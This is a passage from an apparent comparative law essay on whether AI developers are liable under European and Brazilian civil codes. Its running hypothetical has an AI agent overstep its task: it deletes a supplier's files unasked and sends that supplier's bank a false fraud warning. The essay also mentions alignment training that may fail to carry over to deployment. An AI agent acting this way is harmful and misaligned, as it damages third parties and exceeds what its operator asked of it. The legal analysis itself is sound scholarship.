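Defenders of general clauses reply that somebody has to decide cases while legislatures deliberate. Bertolini, who wants a statute, concedes that if someone invented a time machine overnight and it injured a user the next day, a judge could still apply the ordinary fault rule. The EU has been discussing special rules for almost ten years, and people harmed by AI during that time could rely only on existing law.

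The withdrawal of the directive does not require judges to hold back either. The Commission said it withdrew the directive because governments could not agree, so the withdrawal does not settle whether developers should face more liability. The directive was also meant to assist national fault rules, which remain in force without it.

General clauses can also cover conduct that a statute's drafters did not have in mind. Product rules usually concern products already on the market, but some of the recent incidents happened during testing. The fault rule applies to careless testing as well as careless sales.

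Judgments may also help legislatures write better statutes. The internal market committee complained that the Commission had based its impact assessment on hypothetical scenarios instead of real-world data, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. Court cases are one source of such data. The German disputes about false AI statements, for example, show that claimants can obtain injunctions fairly quickly, but that it is much less clear who would pay damages.

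But court cases are a skewed sample of the harm AI causes. Companies with a reputation to defend can afford to sue, while someone who has lost a few hundred euros usually can't, and settlements tend to stay private. When a claim fails for lack of evidence, the judgment records the loss but not its cause. Legislators who wait to learn from the courts may therefore learn least about the cases where proof is hardest, which are the main reason for wanting a statute.

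Even a statute might not help S. The strict-liability rule Bertolini recommends covers only high-risk systems, so S would probably still have to sue D under the general clause.

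## Can behaviour nobody predicted be a fault?

Under the general clause, S must show that D was at fault, and D will reply that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. The reply has some force, because conduct normally counts as careless only if a reasonable person could have foreseen that it might cause damage. But courts ask what D should have foreseen, which may be more than D did foresee, and they often describe the danger in general terms.

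### How much a defendant has to foresee

The new Belgian code spells out what most codes leave to case law. Article 6.6 measures care against the conduct of a prudent and reasonable person in the same circumstances. The official text, Federale Overheidsdienst Justitie's *Wet houdende boek 6 “Buitencontractuele aansprakelijkheid” van het Burgerlijk Wetboek* (2024), lists five things a judge may consider:

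- the reasonably foreseeable consequences of the conduct;
- whether the effort needed to avoid the damage was in proportion to its likelihood, nature and extent;
- the state of technology and scientific knowledge;
- good craftsmanship and professional practice;
- the principles of good administration and organisation.

The list is open-ended, and a judge need not use every item. But foreseeability is almost a condition. According to the drafters' notes, a person who causes damage is at fault only if they could have foreseen that damage would occur and failed to take the necessary measures. They need not have foreseen the exact damage, its extent or who would suffer it. The judge considers what a competent member of the profession could have known at the time. Later discoveries therefore don't count against D, but D can't excuse itself by saying it hadn't kept up with the research.

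Dutch courts have worked out this line in more detail. Kasper Jansen's *Het kennisvereiste bij gevaarzetting* (2006) explains that a court must find that the defendant knew, or ought to have known, of a risk before it considers whether the risk was too great to take. (This is not the Jansen who wrote *Law of Torts/Delict*.) People cannot adapt their behaviour to dangers they have no means of knowing about, and requiring them to try might distort how they act.

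In a 1982 Dutch case, an association put out a rubbish bag containing a liquid from a cleaning cupboard. The liquid was caustic soda, and it squirted into a refuse collector's eye because the crusher in the lorry was not working properly. The appeal court dismissed the claim because an ordinary outsider could not have foreseen this kind of accident. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that anyone who puts out a possibly dangerous liquid must assume that it is dangerous unless they have good reason to think otherwise, and that it does not normally matter whether they could foresee exactly how the injury would happen.

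The same court ruled similarly in 2002 against a dealer in whirlpool baths. He had neglected the usual precautions for water quality at a flower show, and a large outbreak of legionella followed. He could hardly have known how serious the consequences would be, but he should have known in general terms that his neglect could endanger people's health.

The defendant won in two other cases. In the first, a man laid a surfboard loose on his roof rack, and the wind caught it and it injured a child. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that he was not liable, because nobody has to take precautions against a danger they don't know about and have no reason to suspect. In 1994 it also rejected a claim against a woman who had thrown a yew on her garden waste heap, within reach of some horses, which ate it and died. She did not know that yew was poisonous, and the court did not expect her to know or to find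 out.

Dutch lawyers disagree about why the yew case and the caustic soda case ended differently. Some point out that the defendant in the caustic soda case was an association and the defendant in the yew case a private gardener, or that the caustic soda injured a person and the yew harmed horses. Kasper Jansen thinks the facts explain the difference, because an unidentified liquid from a cleaning cupboard is suspicious in a way that a garden shrub is not. D looks much more like the association than the gardener, although S has lost files and sales, whereas the caustic soda victim lost the use of an eye. Dutch courts also require a producer to check what effects a new product will have in its obvious uses, so D cannot simply say that it didn't know.

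D can't rely on never having heard of S either, because a company that sells software for handling orders must expect its customers to have suppliers. In 1984 the court rejected a claim by a stowaway who was hurt in a van, but it did so because the driver had no reason to expect anyone in the back.

### Two readings of an opaque model

Lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from these rules. One is that developers are often not at fault for harm from AI, because the systems are opaque and act on their own. If even a model's engineers cannot tell what it will do, a prudent developer could not have foreseen the harm.

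A developer might go further and plead force majeure. Article 6.7 of the Belgian code excuses a person who could not possibly have complied with the applicable rule of conduct, unless the impossibility was their own fault. The court considers whether the event that prevented compliance was unforeseeable or unavoidable. The drafters did not mean these as two separate tests that the defendant has to pass, which could make the defence easier to use. If a self-driving car suddenly breaks a traffic rule while its driver is only supervising, a court might treat this like a heart attack at the wheel and excuse the driver.

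The example works less well for developers. The car's manoeuvre is external to the driver, but the manufacturer designed the system that performed it. Force majeure also adds little when the rule is the general standard of care. If D took reasonable care, it committed no fault and needs no excuse, and if it didn't, it could hardly claim that taking care was impossible. The defence matters mainly to someone who has broken a specific rule, as the driver did.

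On the opposite reading, the harm was foreseeable enough if D knew, or should have known, when it released the system that it could develop harmful behaviour. After so many public incidents with chatbots, no developer can rule this out. D should therefore have foreseen the unpredictability on which the first reading relies.

On the second reading, S must prove that the danger was foreseeable and also identify a reasonable precaution that D failed to take. Critics can object that this reading makes everything foreseeable, because every release of every model meets the condition if "the model may do something harmful" is a sufficient description of the danger. If foreseeability were the only condition, fault liability would start to resemble strict liability. Because S must also identify a precaution, the argument is mostly about what D could have done rather than what it could have known,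 which is also the emphasis for developers in the Chinese opinions.

How convincing each reading is depends on the grade of harm. For *known failures*, such as false statements about real people, the first reading is wrong. Developers know that their models produce falsehoods, and they can be at fault without having foreseen who the next victim would be. The higher regional court in Hamm reasoned similarly when it said that a careful clinic would have expected its chatbot to invent an answer about the doctors' qualifications.

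For *observed behaviours*, D's position is worse still. D had seen the agent delete files three times, so it knew what could happen and roughly how often. D may not have understood why, but the caustic soda ruling suggests that a defendant can be at fault without understanding how the harm occurs.

The readings conflict mainly over *novel behaviours*. A court that describes the danger as "a false fraud warning to a supplier's bank" will probably find it unforeseeable, because D ran its agent 10,000 times and never saw one. If the court describes it as "a harmful message to somebody outside the business", D has a much weaker defence, because it built an agent that could send messages and knew that the agent sometimes acted unasked. The whirlpool case supports the broader description. The surfboard case shows the risk of making the description too broad, since everybody knows that wind moves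 things.

### The cellar hatch and the confirmation step

Once some harm is foreseeable, a court has to decide which precautions D should have taken. Dutch judges use a test from a Hoge Raad (Supreme Court) judgment about a cellar hatch, *HR 5 november 1965, NJ 1966, 136 (Kelderluik)*.

On 23 February 1961 a Coca-Cola employee was collecting empty bottles at a café in Amsterdam. He opened a hatch in the floor in front of the toilets, stacked some crates beside the hole and went behind the bar to fetch more bottles. A customer on his way to the toilet fell in and broke his leg. The first court blamed only the customer, reasoning that he must have been extremely careless to miss the hole. The appeal court blamed both men. The customer should have looked where he was going, but the employee should have expected that people might not pay full attention, and he could easily have blocked the way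 with chairs, as the café's owner used to do. The court ordered Coca-Cola to pay for half of the damage.

The Hoge Raad upheld this decision. It held that whether somebody who creates a danger must allow for other people's carelessness depends on the circumstances, and it named four:

- how likely it is that people will not take enough care;
- how likely it is that accidents will result;
- how serious the consequences may be;
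- how burdensome precautions would be.

The first factor matters for AI because developers often rely on their customers to supervise the product. D cannot assume that F will check every deletion or keep a backup of every file, just as the Coca-Cola employee could not assume that everyone would look at the floor. If S had been careless too, for instance by keeping no copies of its own, a court could reduce S's compensation, as the court in the Coca-Cola case reduced the customer's.

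The other three factors can be put into numbers, at least for the deletions. At the rate seen in testing, a million runs will produce about 300 deletions. S's repair bill of €20,000 was unusually high. If the average is €2,000, the total is €600,000. If D could also have built in a step that asks for confirmation before any deletion, at a one-off cost of €100,000, it was careless to leave it out. The step would be worth the money even if it prevented only 50 of the 300 deletions.

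D may object that three deletions are too few to establish a rate. With three events in 10,000 runs, the usual 95% range for the true rate is about 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000. At those rates, a million runs would cause roughly €124,000 to €1.75 million in damage. Even the lowest damage figure exceeds the cost of the step, although not by enough if the step stops only some of the deletions.

The cost of the precaution is more open to dispute. Having F's staff approve every run would cost €2 of their time per run, or €2 million for a million runs, and D would be right not to require it. Asking only before a deletion avoids nearly all of that cost, so the result depends on how well S's lawyers specify the precaution. It also depends on the number of runs. Each run carries an expected loss of 60 cents, so a developer that expects fewer than about 167,000 runs would spend more on this confirmation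 step than it would save. A court might then look for a cheaper precaution, such as a clear instruction to F to keep backups.

Belgian judges can make a similar comparison under the second item in article 6.6, though explicit calculations are uncommon in Belgium. The drafters did not want a purely financial test, and judges may also consider inconvenience and the wider social benefits and drawbacks of a precaution. In economic terms, a developer should keep adding safeguards until the next one costs more than the harm it would prevent.

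### Why the sum fails for the false warning

For the false fraud warning, the same calculation gives no useful answer:

| | Unasked deletions | False fraud warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in 10,000 test runs | 3 | 0 |
| Expected in a million runs | about 300 | anything from 0 to about 300 |
| Assumed loss each time | €2,000 | €200,000 |
| Expected total loss | about €600,000 | anything from €0 to about €60 million |

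D should have spent almost any sum on prevention at the top of this range and nothing at the bottom. More testing would narrow the range, but slowly. D would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs. Testing is itself a precaution, and a court could find D careless for doing too little of it. But the court would have to know what a test run costs and what D might have expected to find.

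S can try to avoid the problem by choosing a precaution that does not depend on predicting the particular message. Suppose that for €100,000 D could have restricted its agent to writing only to addresses that F had approved. This would have stopped the fraud warning and every other unrequested message to an outsider. If each false warning causes a loss of €200,000, the restriction pays for itself over a million runs if false warnings occur more than once in two million runs. D's tests are far from sufficient to show that they are rarer than that.

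This is probably S's best argument, but it would require too much of developers if a court accepted it without further evidence. Anyone can imagine a loss so large that even a tiny chance of it would justify an expensive safeguard, and nobody can test for all of them. The judges in the surfboard case required some reason to suspect the danger. S therefore needs evidence that unrequested messages were a real possibility, not merely a conceivable one. The unrequested deletions help because they show that the agent sometimes took consequential steps on its own initiative.

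If S shows fault, foreseeability may still limit how much D has to pay. De Rey notes that the new Belgian code gives it an important role in causation too. Under article 6.18, a defendant is not liable for damage so remote that it would be manifestly unreasonable to hold them responsible, and one criterion is how unlikely the damage was as a consequence of the fault. The example given in the parliamentary hearings was a man who died of a heart attack after seeing an accident that involved his car but not him. Lost sales are a much less surprising consequence of telling a company's bank that the company is a fraud, so this exception would probably not help D.

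### What developers know, and whether it pays to say so

Some of the evidence S needs may come from developers' own research. For example, a leading laboratory might publish a study showing that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, often fails to carry over to situations unlike those it covered.

Such a study would be more useful as evidence about precautions, because it would not show that anyone could have foreseen a false fraud warning. If developers know that good behaviour in training may not carry over to a customer's business, a careful developer would also limit what an agent is able to do, rather than rely on training alone to keep it from writing to outsiders. And if one training method is known to carry over better than another, a court may ask why D used the worse one, taking cost into account. But a study that appears after D has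 released its agent is weak evidence of what D should have known then.

Using a company's safety research against it may seem unfair. It may also seem unwise, because lawyers might advise developers to publish less, and everyone else would then learn less about the risks. The objective standard of care reduces this problem. Once one laboratory has published a finding, every competent developer ought to know it, so a competitor that publishes nothing gains no advantage as far as general knowledge is concerned.

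Knowledge that only one company has raises a separate question, and Dutch courts faced a comparable one over polluted soil. They fixed 1 January 1975 as the date from which businesses in general should have realised that the state would take an interest in cleaning it up. According to Kasper Jansen, a polluter could still be liable for earlier pollution if its special expertise meant that it should have known sooner. On that approach, the best-informed laboratories would become liable first. Their knowledge counts against them whether or not they publish it, but publishing does carry some legal risk in practice, because S can read a publication and may never see an internal memo.

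Courts can limit this disincentive to research by treating it as evidence of care as well as of knowledge, and by holding developers responsible for what proper testing would have revealed. Otherwise, D would have been better off not looking for the deletions.

### Fault after release

A developer can also be at fault for what it does, or fails to do, once the product is in use. Schwenzer (1987), in *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers*, traces the German rule to a 1940 decision. A wholesaler had imported motor taxi parts from the United States and assembled the vehicles in Germany. The brakes were badly designed, but the wholesaler could not have recognised this at first, so it was not at fault for selling the taxis. Customer complaints then accumulated. The Reichsgericht held the wholesaler liable for a later accident because anyone who recognises such a danger must do everything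 that can reasonably be expected of them to avert it.

At that stage the duty arose from complaints that reached the seller anyway. In 1981 the Bundesgerichtshof extended it in two cases about fungicides that a fungus had become resistant to. Under what lawyers call the duty to monitor products, manufacturers of mass-produced goods now had to watch for harmful properties that nobody yet knew of and follow scientific and technical developments in their field.

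The court went further on 9 December 1986 in the Honda case, which concerned a handlebar fairing on a motorcycle. As Schwenzer explains, it held that the duty also covers other companies' accessories if they are so widely used that the manufacturer must take them into account for its own product to be safe. The ruling suits AI agents well because they normally work with other companies' software. D would have to watch for problems when customers connect its agent to common e-mail or accounting programs, and could not dismiss them all as F's responsibility. The court also imposed duties on a foreign manufacturer's German distributor where the distributor was the manufacturer's only representative on the German market. A German subsidiary of an American AI company might be in the same position.

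Under the duty to monitor, the grade of a harm changes over time. A false fraud warning is a novel behaviour until S complains to D, and an observed one afterwards. If D does nothing and the agent sends a false warning about a second supplier a month later, that supplier has a far better claim than S. The German rule demands more than a duty to respond to notices, because D has to look for signs of trouble and cannot wait for a formal complaint. But it does not help S if the warning to S's bank was the first and D had missed no earlier signs.

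What D must do next depends on the danger, and can range from issuing a warning to withdrawing the product. In 1987, German lawyers were divided on how much a manufacturer had to do. Schwenzer argued that a warning is enough where nobody could have discovered the danger at the time of sale, since the manufacturer had done nothing wrong and the buyer could stop using the product or have it repaired. Where the manufacturer had been careless in designing or making the product, a warning is too little. If it were enough, the manufacturer could save money on production, send out a warning later and leave its customers with the risk.

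That reasoning assumes that the person warned is the one in danger. D's warning would go to F, but the next victim would be a supplier that may not know the agent exists. Correcting software is also usually much cheaper than recalling cars. According to a Bundestag document on the new German product liability statute, manufacturers often keep control of their products after release. If D can release an update overnight that blocks messages to outsiders, a court has little reason to let D merely warn F.

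Retraining the model is a less certain remedy if good behaviour in training does not always carry over to use, and D might have to suspend the feature until it has a more reliable fix. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download has fewer options. It can publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but it cannot stop them from using it.

Other countries reach similar results without a separate doctrine. French law, for example, treats it as a fault to keep selling a product with a known defect. In Belgium, the last item in article 6.6 may be useful, because a company with no system for recording complaints and passing them on to its engineers is arguably not well organised, even if no individual employee was careless.

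### The AI Act as a standard of care

D may argue that it complied with the EU's AI Act and that nobody can reasonably expect more. The Act imposes considerable obligations on providers of high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and record-keeping. It would be odd for courts to ignore these obligations when deciding what a careful developer does.

Compliance with safety regulations does not normally exclude fault. Belgian courts have held that a demolition contractor may have to take precautions beyond those in its permit, and that a railway company that has met all its regulatory obligations at an unguarded level crossing must still take reasonable care. A regulator writes rules for typical dangers, and the person carrying out the activity may know of others. D knew about the deletions, so leaving out a confirmation step could still be unreasonable even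 if the Act did not require one.

Compliance with a rule is better evidence of care when the rule addresses the risk that led to the harm. Suppose a company trains and tests a cancer-detection system as the Act and industry standards require, and the system misses a tumour. Having a second doctor review every scan might have caught it, but would have been expensive and found few additional tumours. A court could well decide that the company had done enough. D's case is weaker because its agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the Act's most detailed duties don't apply to it and its compliance with the Act is little evidence of care.

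Breaking the Act is more damaging. In Belgium, breach of a rule that prescribes specific conduct is a fault in itself, and the judge does not ask what a prudent person would have done. This would apply to a provider that deletes system logs it must keep. But many of the Act's duties are less specific. Deployers of high-risk systems, for instance, must take "appropriate" measures to use them as instructed, and a judge can decide what is appropriate only by asking what a prudent person would have done.

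The same circularity affects the Act's duty to manage risks, which covers known or reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the parties disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen a behaviour, this duty doesn't resolve the dispute, because it depends on the same question. S's lost sales are also only loosely related to the interests that the duty protects. That could matter in Germany, where S would have to show under § 823(2) that the Act was meant to protect people like it against this kind of loss. Meyer and Krumm (2025), in conference slides on drones, list the Act's duties of care under that provision, but this is weak support for a point that courts have yet to settle.

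More precise rules would help both victims and developers. Koch and colleagues point out that the more clearly regulation defines proper conduct, the easier it is for victims to prove fault and the less liability law needs to change. Technical standards and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models may eventually supply some of this detail. They don't bind courts, but the Belgian code expressly allows judges to consider professional practice, and a developer that ignores a widely accepted standard will have to explain why. Such standards can only include precautions against dangers that somebody has already thought of, so they will help most with the deletions and least with the fraud warning.

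## Can a developer be liable without fault under existing codes?

S's claim over the false fraud warning is weak under a fault rule because D could hardly have predicted the warning. But some codes contain broad rules of strict liability, under which S would not have to show that D could have predicted it. The rules most relevant to AI cover harm caused by things, dangerous activities and helpers.

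Not every civil code lets a claimant hold a developer liable without fault. In their comparative study of liability for AI, Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues distinguish strict liability for particular risks, general clauses of strict liability, and strict liability for things. Germany has only strict liability for particular risks. Its legislature decides which dangers qualify, and since the airship ruling of 1912 its courts have refused to extend those statutes by analogy. According to Wagner's *Custodian's Liability* (2012), German law also has no equivalent of the French rule on liability for things. A claimant under the German code therefore has to prove fault.

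### Whether software is a thing

Under article 1242(1) of the French Civil Code, the custodian of a thing is liable for the harm it causes, and since the Jand'heur ruling, proving due care has not been a defence. Wagner notes that the thing need not be dangerous and that even an infant can be a custodian. Delebecque writes in *La responsabilité du fait des choses* that French courts have rejected every distinction scholars proposed between kinds of things. In 2000, the Cour de cassation held a company liable for polluting a field with melting fertiliser, although firemen had moved the fertiliser there from a burning warehouse (Vergès, 2014, *Risks and Uncertainties of Scientific Innovations in French Liability Law*).

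Despite that record, the courts are particularly reluctant to apply the rule to things without a physical form, such as software, according to Editions ENI's *Les régimes de responsabilité à l'épreuve de l'IA*, a chapter of a practical guide to AI law. S could try blaming the server on which the agent ran instead. The chapter rejects that argument because an AI system's behaviour follows from its programming or training, not from the hardware. The argument would also help S little against D if the server belonged to F or to a cloud company.

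Article 1242(1) of the French Civil Code does not mention physical form. A government reform draft of April 2016, translated by Dejean de La Batie (2016) in *Proposals Reforming French Civil Liability*, would have limited the rule to "tangible things". Parliament has not enacted the draft, and a 2025 bill by the deputy Jean-Luc Warsmann still cites article 1242(1) as the main rule in force. A French court can therefore still decide that software is a thing.

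If it did, S would have a reasonable case. In La Semaine Juridique's *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?* (2024), the lawyer Philippe Métais explains that the thing must have played an active part in the damage and been abnormal. He expects abnormality to be hard to prove for AI because the algorithms are so complex. That is true if S has to find the origin of a flaw. But under the 2016 draft, a claimant could also have proved that the thing's behaviour was abnormal, and an agent that deletes a supplier's files unasked behaves abnormally whatever the reason. S could show that from F's logs without looking inside the model.

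Belgian law does not give S this option. Article 6.16 of the new code makes the custodian of a *tangible* thing liable without fault for damage caused by a defect in it. The original bill of March 2023 referred to a "thing", as Thiry (2024) recounts in *La responsabilité du fait des choses au sens large*. Members of parliament added the word "tangible" and listed software that is not built into an object among the things they meant to exclude.

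They saw this as codifying existing case law, particularly a 1972 ruling of Belgium's highest court that did not concern software. The lower court had blamed the damage on a defect in an internment centre as a whole, including the services people provided there, and the highest court held that such a combination was not a thing. Some Belgian scholars therefore doubt that the ruling excludes intangible things. They add that a company can direct, monitor and control software much as it does a machine. Thiry calls the reform a missed opportunity to catch up with a digital society.

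Belgian courts recognise what they call a complex thing. For example, a road with a pool of oil on it may be defective even though the road itself is not, provided outsiders see the road and the oil as a single thing. S might argue that F's computer became defective when F installed the agent. Even if a court accepted this, S's claim would be against the computer's custodian. The code presumes that the owner is the custodian, so the claim would be against F rather than D.

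The position changes when the software controls a physical object. Meunier (2026), in *Les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques*, a master's thesis from Liège, gives the example of a Tesla driving on Autopilot, which is plainly a tangible thing. If D's model had steered a warehouse robot that crushed S's goods, S could have relied on article 6.16. Limiting the article to tangible things does keep strict liability away from bad advice and other harmful information, but it is hard to see why S should deserve less protection because the agent destroyed S's files instead of S's goods.

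For the robot, S would have to prove a defect. A thing is defective if, because of one of its characteristics, it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect in the circumstances. This test does not depend on what anyone knew about the thing, so a behaviour that no one had seen before could qualify. Meunier is less sure about behaviour that a system learns after its release, because the drafters had hidden flaws in mind. One possible answer is that the capacity to learn such behaviour is itself a characteristic of the system.

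### The liquid oxygen case

Even a court that treated software as a thing would have to decide who its custodian was. Under the usual French test of use, direction and control, that would probably be F, which was using the agent.

In the 1940s the scholar Berthold Goldman proposed dividing custody in two. The maker would keep custody of a thing's structure (its internal make-up), and the user would have custody of its behaviour (how people handle it). French courts took up the idea after a cylinder of liquid oxygen exploded while its carrier was unloading it, for reasons the expert could not establish. In 1956 the Cour de cassation had to decide whether the carrier or the manufacturer was the custodian. According to Vergès, it chose the manufacturer because, given the particular nature of these containers, the manufacturer had kept supervision and control over them even though the carrier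 had the cylinder.

D's position resembles the manufacturer's. F could not see why the agent wrote to the bank, just as the carrier could not see into the cylinder, and in both cases the cause remained unknown. D may well have kept more control than the gas company did. If the agent runs on D's own servers and D can update or stop it at any time, S could argue that D has direction and control in the ordinary sense. The argument is much weaker against a developer that has published its model for anyone to download.

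The courts divide custody only where a thing has "its own dynamism" and this can show itself dangerously. An AI agent has its own dynamism, since it decides which steps to take, but it is less clear whether it is dangerous in the required sense. Vergès cites a 2010 decision in which the Cour de cassation refused to divide custody of new technological devices that were not dangerous by nature or in the way they worked. A French court could say the same about a program that handles orders, and custody would then stay undivided, most likely with F.

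Lawyers who want to apply the distinction to AI disagree about what it means. In the ENI chapter, the designer has custody of the structure and the user has custody of the behaviour, so D is the custodian of the structure. Métais describes a version in which the structure is the physical object and the behaviour is the algorithm. The hardware maker is then responsible for the structure and the software developer, here D, for the behaviour. As Métais acknowledges, this version does not cover AI without a physical form, so it does not help S.

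Meunier's more basic objection is that nobody can separate the two in practice. The developer chooses the model's architecture and initial training data. The deployer connects the model to its own business, supplies it with data and may train it further, and users influence each output with their requests. When an output is wrong, it may be impossible to tell how much of the error comes from the model and how much from its use. If the agent deleted S's files after misreading an ambiguous instruction from F, both descriptions fit.

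This objection would be decisive if S had to prove which half of the system had failed. But in the oxygen case, the manufacturer bore the loss even though the expert could not explain the explosion. A court could follow that example and treat unexplained conduct as a matter of structure unless D shows that F's instructions caused it. That approach would suit the false warning particularly well, since F had asked for nothing like it.

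Meunier also considers making the developer and deployer joint custodians, each liable to the victim for the whole loss. He finds support in Belgian case law on the shared parts of apartment buildings, but it is thin. The 2010 ruling he cites named a single custodian, the association of owners, and the developer and deployer have no such association. French law does at least allow a victim to hold a custodian and another wrongdoer jointly liable, and leaves the two to divide the cost. ENI's chapter gives a practical reason for including the developer, which usually has more control over the system than the user does and more money to pay damages.

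Outside France and its closest followers, the rule on liability for things is narrower. The Dutch version, article 6:173, covers only movable objects that pose a special danger because they lack the safety one may expect. Italy's article 2051 is stricter towards custodians, whose only defence is that chance caused the harm. Wagner concludes that the French rule has not become established at European level. The two main academic drafts of a common European tort law leave it out and base strict liability on danger.

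### Dangerous activities in Italy and Brazil

A rule based on danger has an advantage for S, because an activity needs no physical form or custodian. Article 2050 of the Italian code applies to anyone who harms another in the course of an activity that is dangerous by its nature or because of the means used. That person must pay unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid the damage. Wagner calls this "semi-strict" liability, because it rests on a presumption of fault that the defendant can rebut by showing due care. Portugal has a similar rule.

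Italian courts have read "dangerous activity" widely enough to include selling a product. In 2009 the Corte di cassazione, Italy's highest civil court, applied article 2050 to the production and sale of tobacco. From 2003, Italy's data protection code extended article 2050 to anyone who caused damage by processing personal data. The court relied on this in a 2016 case in which strangers had captured an online banking customer's access codes and transferred money. It held that the financial institution was liable unless it proved that the cause was force majeure or the customer's own carelessness, mistake or fraud.

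The legislature repealed the provision in 2018, when the EU's data protection regulation took over. The provision is an ambiguous precedent for AI. It shows that article 2050 can apply to harm that happens entirely inside computers and costs the victim only money. But the legislature had to state that the article covered processing personal data, which suggests that this was not obvious from the article itself.

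Brazil's code goes further. The sole paragraph of article 927 imposes liability regardless of fault in cases specified by statute and where the defendant's normal activity, by its nature, involves a risk to the rights of others. Defendants cannot avoid this liability by showing that they took suitable measures, and judges decide which activities qualify.

Brazilian courts have been cautious about holding online platforms strictly liable. In December 2010 the Superior Court of Justice held that offensive messages on Orkut, Google's social network at the time, were not a risk inherent in a content provider's business, so article 927 of the Civil Code did not make Google strictly liable for them. Google still had to remove the messages once it knew of them. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court made platforms liable in more situations, but said expressly that it was not imposing strict liability.

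D would rely on these decisions, but they concern what users post, such as the offensive messages on Orkut. D's own software wrote the fraud warning. If a company builds a system to act by itself, the risk that it will sometimes act wrongly seems inherent in the business in a way that users' insults are not.

### Whether releasing a general-purpose model is dangerous

D can answer that its agent is ordinary business software. The Italian tobacco ruling relied partly on tobacco products having only one purpose, smoking. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of them harmless, and the developer does not choose among them. If danger depends on use, running a chemical plant with the model may be dangerous, but that is the plant operator's activity.

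S's best reply is that D's activity is dangerous because of its scale. A retailer that runs the agent ten times a day will see about one unrequested deletion a year (3,650 × 0.0003), so F's activity hardly looks dangerous. But if D has a thousand such customers, its product will cause about 1,100 deletions a year, or several every working day. The same reasoning would apply to any mass-produced product with a small failure rate, however, and nobody thinks that selling kettles is a dangerous activity. Severity also has to count, and losing order files is far less serious than the explosions and poisonings for which such rules seem designed.

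The academic *Principles of European Tort Law* use a narrower definition. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes due care. D would probably avoid liability under both conditions, because software that handles orders is becoming common and D would deny that the risk of the false warning was foreseeable. S had hoped that the rule would make foreseeability irrelevant, but the definition of danger would then depend on it. Neither the Italian nor the Brazilian text contains these conditions, but judges who want to limit liability might well adopt similar ones.

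The argument that releasing a model is a dangerous activity is much stronger for models that can carry out cyberattacks or help make weapons, because a single failure could do enormous damage. A court could therefore accept that argument for some models without accepting it for D's agent.

If an Italian court did class D's business as dangerous, S's case would be considerably easier, because D would have to prove that it took *all* suitable measures. D left out both a confirmation step before deletions and a restriction on whom the agent could write to. Under the ordinary fault rule, S needed some evidence that unrequested messages were a real possibility. Under article 2050, D would have to explain why a restriction that would have stopped the warning was not a suitable measure. D might still succeed by showing that no careful developer would have thought of the restriction at the time,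 so unpredictability would still matter, whereas it would be irrelevant under the Brazilian clause. D might also argue that EU product liability law displaces the Italian rule.

### Treating an AI agent like an employee

Article 1242 also makes employers liable for damage their staff cause in the functions for which they were hired, according to the translation published by French Business Law. A French employer cannot escape liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee well. Some lawyers would apply the same rule to AI agents by analogy.

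Their main argument is that a company should not avoid liability by replacing its staff with machines. If F had employed a clerk who carelessly deleted S's files, F would have to pay. If F uses an agent instead, it saves the clerk's wages, but S suffers the same harm. The European Commission's expert group accepted this argument in 2019 and recommended that an operator who uses autonomous technology in place of human helpers should be liable to the same extent as for those helpers. Such a rule would compensate victims even when the agent is safer than the clerks it replaced, a situation in which fault liability can leave them with nothing.

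The analogy also deals with unpredictability. An employer can be liable for an employee's act without having foreseen it, and the rule exists largely because employees make mistakes their employers never thought of. If F's clerk told S's bank, without any basis, that S was a fraud, a court would not ask whether F had known of other clerks who did such things.

The rule is hard to apply to AI because it covers harm done by "others", and a program is not another person in law, as ENI's chapter points out. In an earlier study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2020) finds no philosophical, technological or legal reason to regard AI systems as anything but products of human intellect. Bertolini nevertheless accepts that rules on helpers and on things in custody could apply to them, chiefly against owners and users, but warns lawmakers against simply copying old solutions because a machine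 now does a person's job.

A related objection is that the helper must usually have committed a wrong. The French draft of 2016 would have made this explicit by requiring proof of a fact that could make the direct author of the harm liable. An AI agent has no duties and cannot be liable, so the condition, read literally, can never be met. Courts could instead ask whether the conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done it. This is easier where the law judges fault by outward conduct alone, as Belgium's new code does, than where it requires a free and conscious choice.

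It is also easier in Germany, where § 831 requires only that the helper acted unlawfully, not that the helper was careless. But the German employer's defence of careful selection and supervision would also apply. D would cite its 10,000 test runs, and the dispute would again be about how much testing is enough.

Comparing the agent with a human works fairly well in S's case, because a careful clerk would not delete a supplier's files unasked or accuse it of fraud without evidence. The comparison works less well for mistakes no human would make, or for tasks no clerk could do, such as checking a million transactions overnight. The expert group suggested that once machines outperform people, courts should compare them with other available machines. Courts would then need to know what comparable agents do, and S would again have to prove facts about an industry it knows little about.

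Even if a court accepts all of this, it would probably hold F liable, which is the wrong company from S's point of view. The 2016 draft defines the employer as the person with the power to give orders or instructions about the work. F told the agent which orders to handle. D trained the agent and set its general limits, so D looks more like the school that taught the clerk, or at most like an agency that supplies temporary staff. Under the draft, if an employer delegates its authority to another company, that company is liable.

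D would more plausibly count as the employer if it ran the agent itself as a service to the public, as xAI does with Grok. In S's case, F might try to avoid liability by saying that writing to banks was not part of the agent's job. The draft would have excused an employer if the employee acted outside its functions, without authorisation *and* for purposes unrelated to its tasks. A clerk who slanders a supplier out of private spite may meet all three conditions. An agent has no private life that could give it such a purpose, so F would find this defence very hard to use. The draft would also have excused an employer if the victim could not legitimately believe that the employee was acting on the employer's behalf, but S had good reason to believe that an agent handling F's orders was acting for F.

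## Do abuse of rights and good faith reach further than tort?

S's claim over the false fraud warning still has no secure basis in either fault or strict liability. Two other general clauses might supply one. The ban on abuse of rights can make someone liable for an act that the law otherwise permits. Good faith can oblige the parties to a contract to protect each other in ways not written in the contract.

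### An airship and a pine tree

French lawyers originally assumed that nobody commits a tort by exercising a right. Ranieri describes how the courts began to make exceptions in the mid-nineteenth century. The book *Abuse of rights and social responsibility* mentions a famous 1855 judgment from Colmar and calls the use of property solely to cause damage the oldest form of abuse.

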